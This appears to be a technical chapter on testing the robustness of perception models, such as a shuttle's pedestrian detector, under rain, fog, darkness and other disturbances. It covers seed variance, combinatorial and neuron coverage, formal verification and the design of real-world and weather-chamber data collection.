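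Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. In the first weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the average number of days a person is infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. For instance, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. More accurate counts from the same weeks would not help a forecaster choose between them.

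Neural networks have far more adjustable values than this epidemic model. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary choices such as the network's starting values. They tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet images, the strongest versions of several ImageNet-C corruptions, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

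| Test images | Mean accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation between copies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undisturbed | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images. A copy's rank on the ordinary test also poorly predicted its rank on disturbed images. But the seed made little difference to accuracy on brighter images or on ObjectNet. A larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, varied less under pixelation (0.8 points) but more under reduced contrast (1.9 points).

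Two copies of ResNet-50 with equal accuracy still gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary images on average, and to 51% of the ObjectNet images.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies of the model performed about equally well on images from the four camera types in the training data, but their performance varied more on images from a fifth type.

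*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports a more extreme result for a speech-recognition model fine-tuned six times on the same 460 hours of audiobooks, with only the random seed changed. On held-out audiobooks, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the fewest errors on audiobooks had the most on Common Voice. The difficulty of the recordings explains part of this larger spread. Relative to the average error rate, the spread was 1.1% on easy audiobooks, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Six runs of one model are too few to show how large the effect usually is. When Ginjala and colleagues trained a larger model from the same family three times, the error rates differed by up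 to 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

Differences between seeds also make it harder to show that one design is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) simulates comparisons between medical-imaging models and adds these differences to the usual sampling uncertainty. Researchers then need more evidence to claim that one model outperforms another.

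A test result for the shuttle therefore applies to one trained detector, not to the training method. If the makers retrain with the same data and settings but a new random seed, the new detector may find as many pedestrians as before in dry weather but fewer in fog.

The detector's makers can also use this variation to look for weaknesses. Suppose they train ten copies and run them on unlabelled November images. Where the copies disagree about whether someone is in the image, at least one must be wrong, so the makers know which images to label first. Agreement is weaker evidence that the copies are right, because networks trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes.

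### Assumptions about the conditions between tests

To infer anything about an untested condition, a tester has to assume something about how performance varies between conditions.

One common assumption is smoothness, meaning that a small change in a parameter causes only a small change in performance. Suppose the detector finds 97% of pedestrians both at 10 mm of rain per hour and at 20 mm, and this rate never changes by more than 0.2 percentage points per millimetre. Then it must find at least 96% everywhere between the two. The 0.2 limit is hard to justify. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that small changes to an input can greatly change a network's output. An average over many images usually changes more gradually than the output for one image, but equipment can still cause sudden jumps. If the shuttle's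 camera switches to a night mode at 40 lux, results at 60 lux may poorly predict results at 35 lux.

Testers may also miss failures in lighter rain if they assume that more severe disturbances always do more harm and so test only the heaviest rain. Light rain might leave drops on a dirty lens that heavy rain would wash off. Similarly, if the shuttle turns on its headlights below 20 lux, the detector might do worse at 25 lux than at 10.

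A third assumption is that disturbances do not interact, so that a tester can calculate their joint effect from their separate effects. Let *r*₀ be the share of pedestrians that the detector finds in normal conditions, *r*₁ the share in heavy rain alone and *r*₂ the share with a dirty lens alone. If neither disturbance changes the relative effect of the other, the share under both is

$$r_{12} = r_0 \cdot \frac{r_1}{r_0} \cdot \frac{r_2}{r_0}$$

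With *r*₀ = 98%, *r*₁ = 95% and *r*₂ = 94%, this gives about 91%. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing combinations of disturbances, uses a simpler rule that multiplies the raw scores. That rule works when the model makes almost no errors on undisturbed data, but otherwise it counts those errors twice. The paper's object detector scores 82.2% on undisturbed driving images, so the rule would predict 67.6% under two disturbances even if neither had any effect.

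Arif and colleagues do not simply assume independence. They measure pairs of disturbances and compare the results with the prediction using the statistic

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{\sigma} \frac{(\hat r_\sigma - r_\sigma)^2}{r_\sigma(1-r_\sigma)/N}$$

Here σ is a combination of disturbances and severities, *r*<sub>σ</sub> is the predicted score, *r̂*<sub>σ</sub> is the measured score and *N* is the number of images. If the shuttle's detector found 82% of pedestrians in 1,000 independent images with both rain and dirt, instead of the predicted 91%, this combination would contribute about 100 to the sum. Chance would produce a contribution above 3.8 only one time in 20. The makers would have to conclude that rain and dirt interact, and would then need to test them together.

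### Proofs about every input in a neighbourhood

Formal verification can replace some of these assumptions with a proof. ISO/IEC's standard on formal methods, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), describes how engineers write the network as an exact mathematical model, state the requirement mathematically, and use a program to check whether the model meets it. The program returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

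Abstract interpretation is one way to do the check. For example, an image might have only two pixels, with brightness 0.8 and 0.3, and a detector might report a pedestrian if the first pixel is at least 0.25 brighter than the second. To check whether it still reports the pedestrian when the whole image becomes brighter or darker by up to 0.1, engineers replace each pixel with its range of possible values, 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.4. The smallest possible difference is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, which is more than 0.25. This proves that the detector reports the pedestrian for every brightness change up to 0.1, including untested ones.

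Now suppose the detector needs a difference of at least 0.4. The calculated minimum is still 0.3, so the result is inconclusive. The detector would actually work, because a change in overall brightness affects both pixels equally and their difference stays at 0.5. The calculated minimum is too low because the method treats the two pixels' ranges as independent. Such errors can accumulate over the many layers of a real network. Other methods track more of the relationships between values, but they need more computing time, especially for large networks.

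The proof also covers only one picture, not the others in the test set. ISO/IEC call what it proves a local robustness property, and give the example that a network should still classify a photograph of a car as a car after any rotation of up to five degrees. Engineers can repeat the proof for each test image, but pictures of other streets and other people will still lie outside all the neighbourhoods.

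A global property holds for every possible input. Engineers can state such a property for an aircraft collision-avoidance system if each input has a physical meaning, such as distance or speed, because they can specify the valid range of each input. They cannot specify valid street scenes this way because the individual pixels of a camera image have no such meaning.

Even a local proof requires a mathematical description of the disturbance. Engineers can describe a rotation or a uniform change in brightness exactly. Dusk darkens a scene but also brings long shadows, lit windows and glare from headlights, so a proof about uniform darkening does not cover it.

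### From an operating domain to parameters and levels

When testers can't obtain a proof, they have to choose which conditions to test and keep track of those they leave out. For the shuttle, they use the six parameters and their levels to do this. Rain intensity and distance are continuous, and *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that testers must divide such quantities into a finite number of levels before they can count combinations.

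The boundaries between levels should fall where behaviour is likely to change. If the headlights come on at 20 lux, the shuttle's level for lit streets at night (5–50 lux) covers driving both with and without headlights, and the makers should split it. Each split adds work, however. For example, dividing heavy rain into 10–30 and 30–50 mm/h raises the number of condition combinations from 1,152 to 1,440.

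A level can also appear in the data too few times to support a conclusion. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), a study of an aircraft system, checks whether the data contain at least one case in every interval of each parameter. It acknowledges that this does not make the statistics for each interval reliable, and recommends additional measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a parameter's distribution in the data differs from a target distribution, and Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two categorical parameters are associated. If nearly all the images of heavy rain collected by the shuttle's makers came from one dark evening, for instance, they could not separate the effect of rain from that of darkness. The divergence is useful only if the target distribution is realistic. In the aviation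 study, two altitude parameters failed partly because the assumed distribution was much broader than that of realistic encounters.

### Covering all pairs with 16 conditions

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of conditions to test by requiring only that every combination of values for any few parameters appears somewhere in the test. The *t*-way coverage of a dataset is the share of valid combinations of values for *t* parameters that appear in it. A combination is valid if it is possible, and here all 1,152 count as valid.

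For *t* = 2, the shuttle has 15 pairs of parameters. Light and precipitation, with four levels each, have 16 pairs of values, light and fog have 12, and so on. The total over all 15 is 165 pairs of values. One test condition contains 15 of them, one for each pair of parameters, so simple division suggests that 11 conditions might suffice. But no condition can contain more than one pairing of light with precipitation. Since there are 16 such pairings, the makers need at least 16 conditions. The following set achieves this minimum:

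| No. | Light | Precipitation | Fog | Lens dirt | Distance | Clothing contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | daylight | none | none | clean | up to 10 m | high |
| 2 | daylight | light | dense | 5–20% | 10–20 m | high |
| 3 | daylight | moderate | none | up to 5% | 20–30 m | low |
| 4 | daylight | heavy | thin | clean | 30–40 m | low |
| 5 | dusk or dawn | none | thin | up to 5% | 10–20 m | high |
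| 6 | dusk or dawn | light | none | clean | up to 10 m | low |
| 7 | dusk or dawn | moderate | dense | clean | 30–40 m | high |
| 8 | dusk or dawn | heavy | none | 5–20% | 20–30 m | low |
| 9 | lit night | none | dense | clean | 20–30 m | low |
| 10 | lit night | light | none | up to 5% | 30–40 m | low |
| 11 | lit night | moderate | thin | 5–20% | up to 10 m | high |
| 12 | lit night | heavy | none | clean | 10–20 m | high |
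| 13 | unlit night | none | none | 5–20% | 30–40 m | low |
| 14 | unlit night | light | thin | clean | 20–30 m | high |
| 15 | unlit night | moderate | none | clean | 10–20 m | low |
| 16 | unlit night | heavy | dense | up to 5% | up to 10 m | high |

Readers can check that any pair is covered. For example, condition 2 combines dense fog with a lens with 5–20% dirt. The makers still need enough images in each condition to estimate a failure rate, but they now have to film 16 conditions instead of 1,152.

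This set looks very different from the data that the makers might already have. Suppose their summer images show every combination of three light levels (all except unlit night), no rain or light rain, no fog, a lens that is clean or up to 5% dirty, and all distances and clothing. The two datasets then compare as follows:

| Parameters considered together | Possible combinations of values | In the summer images | In the 16 conditions |
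|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 14 (70%) | 20 (100%) |
| 2 | 165 | 79 (48%) | 165 (100%) |
| 3 | 718 | 230 (32%) | 308 (43%) |
| 6 | 1,152 | 96 (8%) | 16 (1.4%) |

A coverage figure is therefore meaningless without the value of *t*. The makers could accurately report 100% coverage for the 16 conditions, even though those conditions leave out more than 98% of the full combinations.

### What pairwise coverage misses

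Combinatorial testing assumes that most failures depend on only a few parameters. This may be true of a particular model, but testing it under the 16 conditions cannot show that it is. The conditions include heavy rain on a lit street at night (condition 12), heavy rain at 30–40 m (condition 4) and a lit street at night at 30–40 m (condition 10). None combines heavy rain, a lit street at night and a distance of 30–40 m, so a detector that misses distant pedestrians only when street lamps light up heavy rain could pass the whole test.

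If a detector needs a minimum level of contrast, it can pass every test of one or two disturbances and still fail when three occur together. Suppose darkness, rain and dirt each remove a third of the remaining contrast in a pedestrian's image, and the detector needs 40% of the original contrast. Any two of them leave 44%, which is enough, but all three leave only 30%.

Some pairs also appear only in easy circumstances. In the table, moderate rain occurs with 5–20% lens dirt only in condition 11, where the pedestrian is within 10 m and wears high-contrast clothing. If the detector passes, the makers learn little about how it performs with the same rain and dirt at 35 m.

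Covering every combination of three parameters would take at least 64 conditions, and every combination of four at least 192. Arif and colleagues try to predict the results for these larger combinations instead of testing them. In their main experiments, they used three disturbances, each at six levels, one of which was no disturbance, which gives 216 combinations. They measured the 91 combinations with at most two disturbances and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the results for the 125 with all three.

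They repeated this on five image and language tasks. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.1 of the measured score, although this figure includes the 91 combinations in the forest's training data. When all three disturbances had a severity of at least 3 out of 5, the predicted average score was off by up to 0.109. Such predictions can help testers decide where to look for weaknesses, but they are too rough to support a claim that performance drops by at most three percentage points. A random forest also averages results from its training data, so it cannot predict a score below the lowest in that data. Scores tended to fall as Arif and colleagues added disturbances, so the untested combinations are the most likely to have scores below that minimum.

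The overall pass rate on a combinatorial test set is also a poor estimate of the failure rate in use. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) points out that these sets spread cases roughly evenly over the chosen categories, regardless of how often each category occurs in practice. Heavy rain appears in a quarter of the shuttle's 16 conditions but in only 2% of its operating hours.

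### Comparing the data with the conditions of use

In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) argue for measuring combinations of conditions in the inputs because accidents often involve several conditions at once. One of their examples is a camera that failed to recognise a white truck. A dataset may contain many white trucks and many bright skies, but no white truck in front of a bright sky.

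Earlier attempts to apply combinatorial coverage to machine learning met the criticism that most theoretically possible combinations never occur naturally. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), a group that included Kuhn, proposed comparing two datasets instead. If *S* is the set of *t*-way combinations in the training data and *T* the set in the data from use, a simple version of the measure is

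$$\frac{|T \setminus S|}{|T|}$$

This is the share of combinations encountered in use that are missing from the training data. If the shuttle encounters all 165 pairs and its makers train the detector only on the summer images, the share is 86/165, or 52%. Lanus and colleagues illustrated their method on transfer learning, where developers apply a model trained on one dataset to a different one.

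The correct answer can also be one of the parameters. If every training photograph of a wolf contains snow and no photograph of a husky does, a classifier can score well by recognising snow. Counting pairs of animal and background would reveal that huskies in snow are missing.

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used combinatorial coverage to select data from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They could choose test sets that were harder for a model and training sets that made it more robust. But handwritten digits are a much simpler problem than street scenes. Later results show that coverage can correlate with classification errors, but that its usefulness depends heavily on the dataset.

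None of these measures accounts for how often each combination occurs, but *Good–Turing estimation* can, by estimating the frequency of things not yet seen. If *N* random observations include *N*₁ types that appear exactly once, the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen type is about *N*₁/*N*. Suppose the makers record 5,000 random encounters with pedestrians, and 60 condition combinations appear exactly once. About 60/5,000, or 1.2%, of future encounters will then involve a combination they have not recorded.

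*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this idea to combinations that appear in the data but too rarely. In one example, a dataset for recognising human activities has 307 cases of walking but only 122 each of falling forwards and backwards. With a minimum of 150 cases per activity, walking has enough data but neither kind of fall does. Dividing the activities more finely also increases the estimated share of use with too little data, so the estimate depends on the choice of levels as well as on the data.

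### Coverage measured inside the network

Other researchers avoid choosing parameters by measuring which parts of the network the tests activate. They took the idea from ordinary software testing, where a tester records which lines of a program have run, because a fault in a line that never runs cannot show up. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input:

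$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n : \text{output of } n \text{ on } x > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{\text{number of neurons}}$$

Here *T* is the set of test inputs and *t* is the threshold. The 10,000 MNIST test images reached between 57.7% and 83.6% coverage on three digit-reading networks, which left room for improvement. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100%, and reports that further tests found failures after coverage had reached 100%. Coverage depends on the network and the threshold, and nobody has shown which threshold would indicate an adequate test.

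Researchers have since proposed finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several, including k-multisection coverage, which divides the range of each neuron's output on the training data into *k* sections and counts how many the tests reach. Surprise adequacy measures how much the network's internal response to a test input differs from its responses to the training data. A tester could use it to pick out unusual images for labelling, even without knowing what makes them unusual.

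Evidence that such measures track failures is weak. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives its main finding in its title. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) altered test inputs to increase neuron coverage. The resulting test sets revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and skewed the networks' predictions towards some classes. These experiments used adversarial inputs, so they do not directly show how well neuron coverage would predict failures in fog or rain.

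Theory also gives little reason to expect a close connection. An ordinary program runs different lines for different inputs, whereas a standard neural network performs nearly the same calculations for every image. A fault usually lies in how the network combines the outputs of many neurons, and tests can activate each neuron separately without producing the harmful combination. Neuron coverage may be more useful for other purposes, such as selecting training data. In AIST's *Technical Report on Machine Learning Quality Evaluation and Improvement* (2024), removing training examples that produced unusually low or high neuron coverage and retraining the networks made them more robust without making them less accurate.

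### The parameter nobody listed

In November, the afternoon sun is low enough to shine straight into the shuttle's camera. A light meter would still show more than 1,000 lux, so the makers would record the condition as daylight. They could test all 1,152 combinations, with plenty of images in each, and still have no image with the sun in the lens. Their coverage would be 100% for every value of *t* because the direction of the light is not one of the six parameters.

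The same happens when a parameter has only one value in all the data. If the makers record everything with a single camera, they may not think of the camera as a parameter. In the retinal study by D'Amour and colleagues, the copies differed clearly only on images from a camera type missing from the training data. If the researchers had tested only the four types in the training data, they could have covered every listed combination of patient and disease without noticing the problem.

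Unexplained variation in results can reveal some missing parameters. Suppose the detector finds 97% of pedestrians in one set of 300 independent images and 80% in another, even though all six parameters are at the same levels in both. The standard error of the first result is about one percentage point, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The makers should look for something else that differs between the two sets of images, such as the direction of the sun, and add it to the list of parameters.

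This works only if the condition occurs somewhere in the data. A random sample of real journeys will include low sun about as often as the shuttle encounters it, even if nobody has thought of it, whereas a set of staged scenes may leave it out. If the sample comes only from summer, the makers may not discover the problem until the shuttle is in use.

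## Collecting real data under varied disturbances

The shuttle makers' summer images contain no November fog, and it can't be calculated from them, so the makers have to record it. Because this may take a whole winter, they should decide beforehand what to film and how to analyse the recordings. The robustness-testing workflow in ISO/IEC (2021) includes a written protocol for this purpose, similar to the plan for a clinical trial. ISO's draft standard also requires testers to set the largest acceptable performance drop before the test, so that they can't choose a limit afterwards that the model happens to meet.

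### Choosing parameters and measuring them

ISO's draft describes two ways to find the disturbances that matter. In the top-down method, testers break the operating domain into parts, such as weather, lighting and road conditions. In the bottom-up method, they start from failures in the field and look for causes that nobody had listed. The draft recommends the top-down method at the start of a project, when there are no field failures to study.

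A hazard analysis works top-down, starting with the harm. The makers ask how the shuttle could hit somebody, then which conditions could make the detector miss that person. Published lists of conditions help them avoid gaps. *Is it Safe to Drive?* (Guo, Kurup and Shah, 2018) lists road damage, construction sites, unusual obstacles and the behaviour of other road users alongside weather and light. It also mentions partly hidden objects, which none of the shuttle's six parameters covers. The makers can keep the six for planning but also log the direction of the sun and how much of each pedestrian is visible, then check whether either one explains the failures.

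Next, the makers set the levels of each parameter and choose an instrument to measure it. A weather station ten kilometres away may record 12 mm of rain per hour while the street gets 2 mm, so the rain gauge should be on the route. The shuttle can carry a light meter and a visibility sensor, and a photograph of a white card shows how much of the lens is dirty.

The type of weather is a poor substitute for such measurements. K-Radar, a driving dataset with camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data, groups its 58 recordings by type of weather. *RAF* (2026) regrouped them by how much of the camera image the weather hid. The image was clear in 21 recordings, partly hidden in 28, and showed no visible objects in 9. This grouping is better for explaining a camera's failures, but the makers also need the rainfall in millimetres to decide how heavy the rain must be before they withdraw the shuttle.

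### Matched pairs and separate sets

ISO's draft distinguishes three types of dataset. A common dataset is a representative sample of the data the model will process in use. Testers can use it to measure overall performance, but to measure a performance drop they must alter the data or divide them by condition.

Instance-level contrastive data consist of pairs, each with a normal and a disturbed version of the same case. Ideally, the two versions differ only in the disturbance, so any change in the model's output must come from it. Set-level contrastive data consist of two separate collections, one normal and one disturbed, which may differ in size and source. They are easier to obtain, but testers can attribute a drop in performance between them to the disturbance only if the collections are otherwise alike.

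Pairs can also help estimate the drop more precisely. Suppose the makers photograph 500 pedestrians in both clear air and fog. The detector finds 445 in both versions, 40 only in clear air, 5 only in fog, and 10 in neither. The drop is (40 − 5)/500, or 7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Two separate sets of 500 with the same success rates would give a standard error of 1.5 points. Pairing improves precision only modestly here. Its greater benefit is that it keeps differences such as busier streets or smaller people in the fog images from affecting the comparison.

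According to the draft, testers can acquire data by selecting cases from existing recordings, creating new data, searching an archive for pairs, or transforming data they already have. Creating new data includes staging and filming a scene as well as generating images with a model. Selecting existing recordings is inexpensive but depends on what the archive contains. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) reports that of 10,000 labelled images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, only 1,346 showed fog, night, rain or snow, and only 23 of those showed fog.

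ACDC therefore introduced its own dataset of the same name, recorded over several days of driving around Switzerland. Each recording in bad conditions contained only one of the four disturbances. The researchers then drove the same route in clear daylight and matched the images by GPS position. The dataset has 4,006 labelled images, about 1,000 per disturbance, each with a clear-daylight counterpart.

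The task was to assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road or person. The score for a class is the number of pixels correctly assigned to it, divided by the number that either the model or the labellers assigned to it, and the overall score averages this over the classes. A network called HRNet, trained on the clear-weather dataset Cityscapes, scored 80.4% on Cityscapes and 35.3% on ACDC:

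| ACDC test images | HRNet trained on Cityscapes | HRNet trained on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 38.4% | 74.7% |
| Night | 20.6% | 65.3% |
| Rain | 44.8% | 77.7% |
| Snow | 35.1% | 76.3% |
| All | 35.3% | 75.0% |

The 45-point fall reflects differences in town and camera between Cityscapes and ACDC, as well as weather and darkness. ACDC's image pairs could separate these effects, but the 2021 labels cover only the disturbed images, so testers cannot score a model on both images in a pair. The right-hand column shows that the disturbed images still contain most of the information, since a network with suitable training can use it. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the parts of each recording where the disturbance was intense, so the scores reflect performance in thick fog better than in typical fog.

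For a pedestrian detector, the score for people matters more than the average over classes. Sakaridis and colleagues trained another network, DeepLabv3+, separately for each disturbance. Its overall score was lowest at night (59.2%), but its score for people was lowest in fog (53.5%, compared with 67.4% at night). They suggest that fog especially hurts performance on small, distant objects. The foggy routes may also have had more people in the distance.

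ACDC's pairs are only approximate, because cars and pedestrians moved between the two drives. *WeatherBench* (2025) obtained closer matches by using machines to create haze, rain or snow in front of a camera on a tripod, photographing the scene, and taking the clear image after the scene had returned to its original state.

Exact pairs are easier to make for speech, because testers can record the same sentence with one microphone 30 cm away and another 4 m away. IDD-AW, from the research institute IIIT, contains 5,000 images of Indian roads in bad weather and low light, with each colour image paired with a near-infrared image taken at the same time. Testers can use these pairs to compare two sensors in the same fog, but not to compare fog with clear air. According to *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), existing real lidar datasets are not paired across either sensors or weather.

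### Choosing combinations to record

The simplest design changes one parameter at a time. The makers choose a baseline, such as a nearby pedestrian in a high-contrast coat on a dry, clear day, and then switch each parameter in turn to each of its other levels. This takes 15 conditions. If the detector does worse when only the rain has changed, rain is the only listed parameter that can explain the drop. But the 15 conditions contain only 85 of the 165 pairs of values, and none combines rain with darkness.

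The 16 conditions in the earlier covering set contain all 165 pairs. They are better for finding failures, but those failures are harder to explain because any two conditions differ in at least two parameters.

A crossed design includes every combination of the chosen parameters, so it shows their separate effects and how those effects depend on each other. Crossing all six would take 1,152 combinations, but some parameters are much quicker to vary than others. One person can walk towards the camera from 40 m away, change coats and repeat the walk, which covers eight combinations in a few minutes. If the makers also swap between clean and dirty lens covers, they have to wait for only 48 combinations of light, precipitation and fog. Statisticians call this a split-plot design. All the walks on one evening share the same rain, so the makers learn less about rain from them than from walks on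 separate evenings.

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) covers every combination of its chosen light and camera settings. In a dark room, the researchers displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off. For the test set, they combined three levels each of light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, for 27 settings under each lighting condition. They also photographed each picture five times with automatic exposure under each lighting condition. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs, including a validation set with 64 settings.

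In the crossed design, the effect of lighting depended on the camera's exposure setting. Switching the lamps off changed the accuracy of four models by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure, but by up to 18.2 points with a fixed manual setting. A test that varied only the light and kept the camera on automatic would have missed this interaction.

Overall, ResNet-50 was correct on 86.3% of the original pictures but only 32.2% of the photographs taken with automatic exposure. Automatic exposure did worse than choosing one of the 27 manual settings at random, which would give 50.2% on average. The best settings reached 80.1%.

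That result may partly come from photographing a bright screen in a dark room. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) later introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, which contains 192,000 photographs taken under six kinds of lighting. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains that these are photographs of printed pictures, which reflect light as most real objects do. Across 12 models, accuracy on the new photographs averaged 34.2% with automatic exposure and 21.4% with a random setting. On the screen photographs, the same models had averaged 59.8% with automatic exposure and 65.6% with a random setting. Changing the test setup can therefore reverse a conclusion about automatic exposure. Since both the lighting and the type of object changed between the two collections, the averages do not show which of them made the new photographs harder to classify.

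Crossing only some parameters is a common compromise. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses recordings from five cameras on four types of route: campus, highway, residential and rural. Each route has recordings in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light. The campus also has recordings in good light, which brings the total to 25 scenarios. The design crosses disturbances with routes but not weather with light, so it has no separate scenario for rain in the dark. Only the campus has a scenario in normal conditions, so the other routes have no baseline for calculating a performance drop.

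### Rare conditions and re-weighting

Sampling journeys in proportion to use gives a direct estimate of the overall failure rate but few cases from rare conditions. If 2% of the shuttle's encounters with pedestrians happen in heavy rain, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about 20 of them. The makers can instead record far more encounters in heavy rain than their share of use, then correct for this by re-weighting. Suppose they get these results:

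| Condition | Share of encounters in use | Encounters tested | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 2% | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| All other conditions | 98% | 500 | 10 | 2% |

The detector missed 70 of 1,000 pedestrians in the test, or 7%, but half the test took place in heavy rain. To estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, the makers multiply each condition's miss rate by its share of use:

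$$\hat p = \sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k = 0.02 \times 12\% + 0.98 \times 2\% = 2.2\%$$

Here *w*ₖ is the share of condition *k* in use and *p̂*ₖ is the miss rate measured in it. If the *n*ₖ encounters in each condition are independent, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n_k}}$$

The standard error of the overall estimate is 0.61 percentage points. A proportional sample of 1,000 would have reduced it to about 0.46 points, but would have included only 20 encounters in heavy rain. The standard error for heavy rain alone would then have been 7.3 points, compared with 1.5 points with 500 encounters. Oversampling is therefore worthwhile when the makers want to make a separate claim about heavy rain, but it can make the overall estimate less precise.

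Each condition's weight must be its share of what is counted in the test, in this case encounters. Heavy rain may make up 2% of operating hours but only 1% of encounters if fewer people walk in it. The makers can correct a wrong weight without new recordings. If heavy rain's share were 5%, for example, the same miss rates would give 2.5% overall. But if all 500 encounters in heavy rain took place in daylight, reweighting cannot give the miss rate for heavy rain at night.

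### Weather chambers

Makers who need 500 encounters in heavy rain may wait a long time for them on the street, because natural weather "cannot be dialled in" (*FogDrive*, 2026). Weather chambers solve this problem for part of the operating domain.

The French research centre Cerema has a 30 m fog and rain chamber, described in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020). Its instruments can measure visibility from 5 to 1,000 m and record rainfall every second. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) reports that operators can choose between small and large fog droplets, so testers can check whether visibility alone describes the fog well enough. For *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019), researchers filled the chamber with fog until visibility was 10 m, then kept recording as it cleared to 100 m. This gave them a continuous range of fog severities from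 a static scene.

Chambers are best at producing severe conditions. The rain system at the German test centre CARISSMA covers an area 50 m long and 4 m wide and produces 16 to 98 mm of rain per hour, according to *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023). This covers most of the shuttle's heavy rain, but not its light or moderate rain. *LIBRE* (2020) tested lidars in a 200 m long chamber run by the Japanese institute JARI, in fog with visibility between 10 and 80 m. The shuttle's dense fog includes visibility of up to 200 m, and its thin fog up to 1,000 m. The makers would still have to film thin fog and light and moderate rain outdoors. Cerema's chamber is also too short for pedestrians 30–40 m away.

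Artificial rain can also differ from natural rain. In JARI's chamber, the lidars detected vertical "rain pillars", and *LIBRE* concludes that chambers need better rain systems. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024), which used a pedestrian dummy at CARISSMA, prioritized repeatable rain over realistic rain. That is reasonable for comparing two sensors, but the shuttle's makers want to predict failures on a real street. They could measure how closely the artificial rain matches natural rain. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) describes how the REHEARSE team did this. They recorded rain intensity, drop sizes, wind and visibility, and compared the artificial rain with measurements of natural rain and a standard formula for drop sizes. Their targets stood 10 to 112 m away.

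Even rain with realistic drops may not affect the camera realistically. WeatherBench was recorded with a regularly cleaned lens, and at night the camera was placed near lights to make the streaks of rain more visible. Both choices suit a dataset meant for training and testing programs that remove weather from images. But a shuttle in service would have drops and dirt on its lens, and would often drive through rain that is barely visible in the image.

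### Parameters that occur together

Rain usually comes with dark clouds, and in winter it often falls at dusk, so simply comparing wet and dry images mixes the effects of rain and low light. Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in daylight when it is dry and 4% when it rains, and at dusk it misses 8% when it is dry and 10% when it rains. Rain adds two percentage points in either light. But if 90% of the dry images show daylight and 80% of the rainy ones show dusk, the detector misses 2.6% of pedestrians in the dry images and 8.8% in the rainy ones, so rain seems to add more than six points.

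The makers can remove this error by comparing rain with dry weather separately in daylight and at dusk, if they have enough images of all four combinations. If all their dry images are from daylight and all their rainy ones are from dusk, they cannot separate the effect of rain from that of dusk. Cerema's pedestrian dataset avoids this problem by including good weather, light and heavy rain, and light and heavy fog, each by both day and night (*Baselines and a datasheet for the Cerema AWP dataset*, 2018).

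Even careful collectors can accidentally vary two parameters together. For the ACDC dataset, Sakaridis and colleagues mounted their camera in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. Any difference between the clear and rainy images therefore includes the effect of the windscreen.

Random assignment protects well against such links. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) used it for ObjectNet, the collection of objects in unusual positions mentioned earlier. They asked people to photograph household objects, but assigned the room, object rotation and camera angle at random. In the resulting 50,000 photographs, chairs, for example, were no longer nearly always upright. Image classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these photographs than on ImageNet.

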